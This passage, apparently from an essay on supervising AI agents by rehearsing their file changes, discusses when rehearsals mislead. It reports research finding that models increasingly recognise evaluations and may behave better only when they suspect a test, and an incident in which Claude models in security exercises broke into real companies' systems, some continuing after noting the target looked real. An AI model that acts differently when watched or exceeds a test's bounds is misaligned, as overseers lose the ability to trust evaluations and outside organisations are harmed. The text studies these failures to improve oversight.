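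A rehearsal also shows only one of the ways the agent might do the job. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the agent may act differently the next time. If it takes a harmful route in 5% of runs, one rehearsal has a 95% chance of missing it, and ten have a 60% chance of all missing it. A 95% chance of seeing the harmful route at least once would require 59 rehearsals. YoloFS avoids this problem because the user accepts the changes from the run they have inspected, and the agent doesn't do the job again.

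This works only for effects that the computer can hold back. Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that, so YoloFS can ask for permission before letting the agent open a sensitive file. An email can wait in the outbox, but then no reply will come. If the rest of the job depends on the reply, the rehearsal has to stop or use an invented one.

### When the agent recognises a test

A rehearsal is a good guide only if the agent would behave the same way in the real job. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it always would. For the study, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to test models for covert actions such as lying and sabotage. The researchers also read the reasoning the models produced before acting.

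In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% for an early version of the model to 20.6% for a late one. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

Further tests on OpenAI's o3 model showed that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely. Training against covert actions reduced them from 13% to 0.4% of test results. But mentions of being evaluated also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5%, so part of the improvement may have come from the model behaving better only when it suspected a test.

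How much this matters depends on how often an agent recognises a rehearsal. An agent might do something harmful in 10% of real jobs but never in a rehearsal it recognises. If it recognises 20% of rehearsals at random, the harm still appears in 8% of all rehearsals, which is plenty of warning. If it recognises 90%, the harm appears in only 1%. The rehearsals would be even more misleading if the agent mainly recognised the ones that gave it an opportunity to do harm.

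On that reasoning, 20.6% is less alarming than the tenfold rise. The rise comes from only two points in a single run, and both are older than today's models. The measure also counts only recognition that the model puts into words. Recognition doesn't always lead to good behaviour, either. Apollo Research found that models often misread the purpose of a test, and sometimes took the covert action after guessing the purpose correctly.

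Holding back the agent's changes on every real job would help, because the agent would have no separate rehearsal to detect. It might still be less careful if it had information that the user could undo its work.

### Rehearsals that reached real systems

An agent can also mistake a real system for a test. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security exercises. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the models were supposed to find hidden information in simulated networks. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner had left them connected.

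Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but companies run many tests. The first incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until July. Two of the three organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

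In four of the six runs, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model targeted the real one. In two of those runs, the model noted in its reasoning that the target seemed real but concluded that it must be part of the exercise. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, another model stopped once it recognised a real system. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals, and said that most were mistaken about whether the environment was real.

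Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not isolate it from real systems, and may remove its reason to stop if the isolation fails. Designers have to block its connections to those systems, and someone has to verify this without relying on the agent's report.

The same thing could happen on a small scale with the old files. If the copied folder still contains a working shortcut to the real shared drive, the rehearsal will delete real files. The user would see those deletions in the list and assume they could still reject them. This is a practical concern, since 42% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed involved files outside the project. YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach, including those outside the project folder.

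### What carries over from plants

The evidence for predictor displays is the least applicable to AI agents. An operator can often see a temperature drifting towards its limit, but can't predict from an agent's 199 safe file deletions whether the 200th will be safe. Averaging doesn't help either, because a single wrong character can delete a home folder instead of one file.

Dead time is less of a problem for many agent tasks, since a deleted file disappears at once, but there is a delay before anyone notices the harm. Nobody would notice the loss of the price list until the next billing run, and by then the agent might have done many more jobs the same way. Outcome feedback would arrive as late as it does in a slow plant and would be harder to trace to one action.

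The scheduling experiments are a closer match to an AI agent's work, because sending ingots to furnaces is also a series of separate choices. The soaking-pit controllers had to abandon plans when events elsewhere in the works made them out of date. The same problem arises if a colleague starts using an old file after the rehearsal. The computer can at least check whether anything about the files has changed since the rehearsal and prompt the user to look again. It can also recheck the price of a flight, but it can't stop the airline from changing it.

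Agents are easier to supervise than plants in one respect, because the user often has an easy alternative, such as leaving the old files alone. Having something else to try is one condition for a useful closed-loop forecast. Pausing the cleanup also does no damage, whereas the tank keeps heating while its supervisor thinks. The microworld results from systems that wait for the person are therefore more relevant here than those from the water plant, where deadlines kept passing. The water plant results become more relevant if the agent is handling an urgent repair or a sale that is about to end.

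An agent's user can also sometimes undo an action, which the tank's operator never can. The user then doesn't have to predict a mistake, as long as someone notices it while the old version still exists. For the price list, keeping deleted files for two months would protect the user better than a rehearsal, because the billing program would fail and expose the mistake while the file was still recoverable.
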